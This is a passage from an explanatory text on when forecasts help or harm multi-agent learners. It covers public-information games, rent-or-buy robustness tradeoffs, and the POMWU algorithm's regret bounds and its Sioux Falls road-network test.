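| No forecast | 0% | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 32 | 89% | 0.025 | 0.021 |

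A poor public forecast makes the group worse off, and raising its precision from 1 to 2 slightly increases the harm. The forecast is better than none only if its precision is above 8, which is half the precision of a private estimate. These agents know exactly how precise the forecast is, so misplaced trust doesn't cause the harm.

The formula implies that the public forecast is better than none when α > (2r − 1)β, so it helps whenever it is at least as precise as the private estimates or matching the others gets no more than half the weight. Svensson (2005) argues in a reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model actually supports transparency.

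Whether agents overreact to public or private information depends on the game. Morris and Shin find that agents who prefer to differ from each other, such as robots choosing between corridors, rely too much on their private information. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows for a wider class of economies that a motive to match others makes behaviour more sensitive to public information. A forecaster that serves a whole team may therefore need to be more accurate when its agents gain by matching each other.

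### Limiting the damage from a bad forecast

Even if no guarantee rules out harm, a designer can try to limit it. Computer scientists who study algorithms with predictions judge an algorithm by its *consistency* and *robustness*. Consistency is how close the algorithm gets to the best possible result when the prediction is right. Robustness is how far it can fall short of that result, however wrong the prediction is.

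A standard example is the choice between renting and buying. Suppose a robot team needs a charger for an unknown number of days and can rent one for 1 a day or buy one for 10. With perfect foresight, the team would buy on the first day if it needed the charger for at least ten days, and rent otherwise. Without any forecast, it can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. In the worst case it then pays 19, compared with 10 with perfect foresight.

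A cautious team can use a forecast to choose when to buy a charger. If the forecast is at least ten days, the team buys on day 5. Otherwise, it buys on day 20 if it still needs the charger. The table gives the highest possible cost as a multiple of the best cost.

| Rule | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast and buy on day 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Trust the forecast completely | 1 | No limit |
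| Buy on day 5 or day 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The cautious rule gains from a correct forecast and limits the damage from a wrong one. But if the forecast is wrong, the rule's worst case is still worse than the worst case of ignoring the forecast. Golowich and Moitra's method for Q-learning with advice makes a similar tradeoff.

### Forecasting a game that keeps changing

*Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies how forecast errors affect several agents in a game whose payoffs change from round to round. A simple example shows why forecasts can be valuable. In even rounds, a player's first action gives a payoff of 1 and the second gives 0, and in odd rounds these payoffs are reversed. Always choosing the same action gives an average of 0.5, while a player who predicts the pattern gets 1 every time. Earlier guarantees for changing games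 are useless here because the payoffs change so much, even though the changes are perfectly predictable.

In the general model, a state such as the weather determines the payoffs in each round. Every agent predicts the state and then acts. Afterwards it learns the true state and the payoff each of its actions would have produced, given how the others played. The agent uses its prediction to choose an action, but the prediction doesn't change its reward.

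Their algorithm, POMWU, works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a separate record for each possible state of how much each action has cost.
2. It uses the record for the predicted state and gives cheaper actions a higher probability. It counts the latest cost in that state twice, as a guess that the next round there will be similar.
3. Once it learns the true state, it updates the record for that state.

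Suppose a driver predicts snow. Over past snowy days, the hill road has a total loss of 6 and the valley road 2, including losses of 1 and 0 on the latest snowy day. Counting that day twice gives totals of 7 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the roads get weights of e^(−3.5) and e^(−1), so the driver takes the valley road with a probability of about 92%.

#### What happens as the errors increase

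Capitaine and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed choice for each state, given what the other agents actually did. Let L be the largest number of wrong predictions by any agent over T rounds. If all J agents use POMWU, with K actions each and m possible states, each agent's regret is at most of the order of

[(L + m) ln K]^(3/4) · T^(1/4) · √J,

provided that T is large enough compared with J²L. With five states, increasing the number of wrong predictions from 5 to 75 multiplies this bound by about 4.8. If L stays below a fixed number, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the bound grows with T no faster than a standard bound for games that never change. But if the forecaster keeps getting the same share of rounds wrong, L grows in proportion to T. The bound then grows in proportion to T as well, and no longer shows that the average regret disappears.

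The group's total cost also depends on the errors. In games that satisfy a further condition, as many traffic games do, the average total cost is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost, plus two terms. One is proportional to the total number of wrong predictions by all agents divided by T, and the other vanishes over time.

The paper's robustness guarantee covers arbitrary opponent behavior but not arbitrarily bad forecasts. If the forecaster in the alternating game predicts "even" in every odd round and "odd" in every even round, the agent learns the right action for each state but always uses the record for the wrong state, so its average payoff approaches 0. Without the forecast, it could get 0.5 by always choosing the same action.

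An agent could avoid this by keeping its records by forecast instead of by true state. It would then learn that a forecast of "even" means the second action is better, just as the robot can do the opposite of a forecast that is usually wrong. But its old records would mislead it if the forecaster later improved.

#### A test on a road network

Capitaine and colleagues tested POMWU on a model of the road network in Sioux Falls, with 91 agents, five routes for each agent and five possible road conditions. The agents learned to predict the conditions while they learned to choose routes. Over 20,000 rounds, POMWU had much lower regret than a version that ignored the conditions, whose regret grew steadily. Rounds with wrong predictions accounted for a large and increasing share of POMWU's regret, because the agents learned good routes for each condition but their predictions improved slowly.

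The test shows that a forecaster that is still learning can be better than none. Because the test didn't set the error rate directly, it can't show how many mistakes would cancel the benefit. The agents also had much more feedback than most reinforcement learners get. After every round they learned the true road conditions and how the routes they didn't take would have turned out, while a team with a sparse reward may finish thousands of episodes without learning whether its forecast was any good.

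### Conditions for each side of the argument

| Premise | Holds if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can ignore the estimate | The estimate is an input, or trains a policy that the agent doesn't have to use | The estimate sets a direct bonus or replaces the task reward |
| The agent can tell how good it is | Task feedback is frequent and the forecaster's reliability is stable | Successes are rare, or the forecaster's reliability changes faster than the agent can measure it |
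| Others don't react | The agent is alone, or the others' policies stay fixed | The others learn, or know that the agent has the estimate |

If all three premises hold, an estimate can't lower the return of an agent that makes the best use of it, although learning to use it may take time. If the other agents do react, the estimate still can't lower the agent's equilibrium return in a two-player zero-sum game. In a team game, extra information can't make the best equilibrium worse, but the team may not reach it.

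If a premise fails, the estimate may still help, as the forecast-based bonus did when both stag hunters received it. To find out whether it does, a designer has to train the same agents with and without the estimate, long enough for the others to adapt, and compare their task returns.
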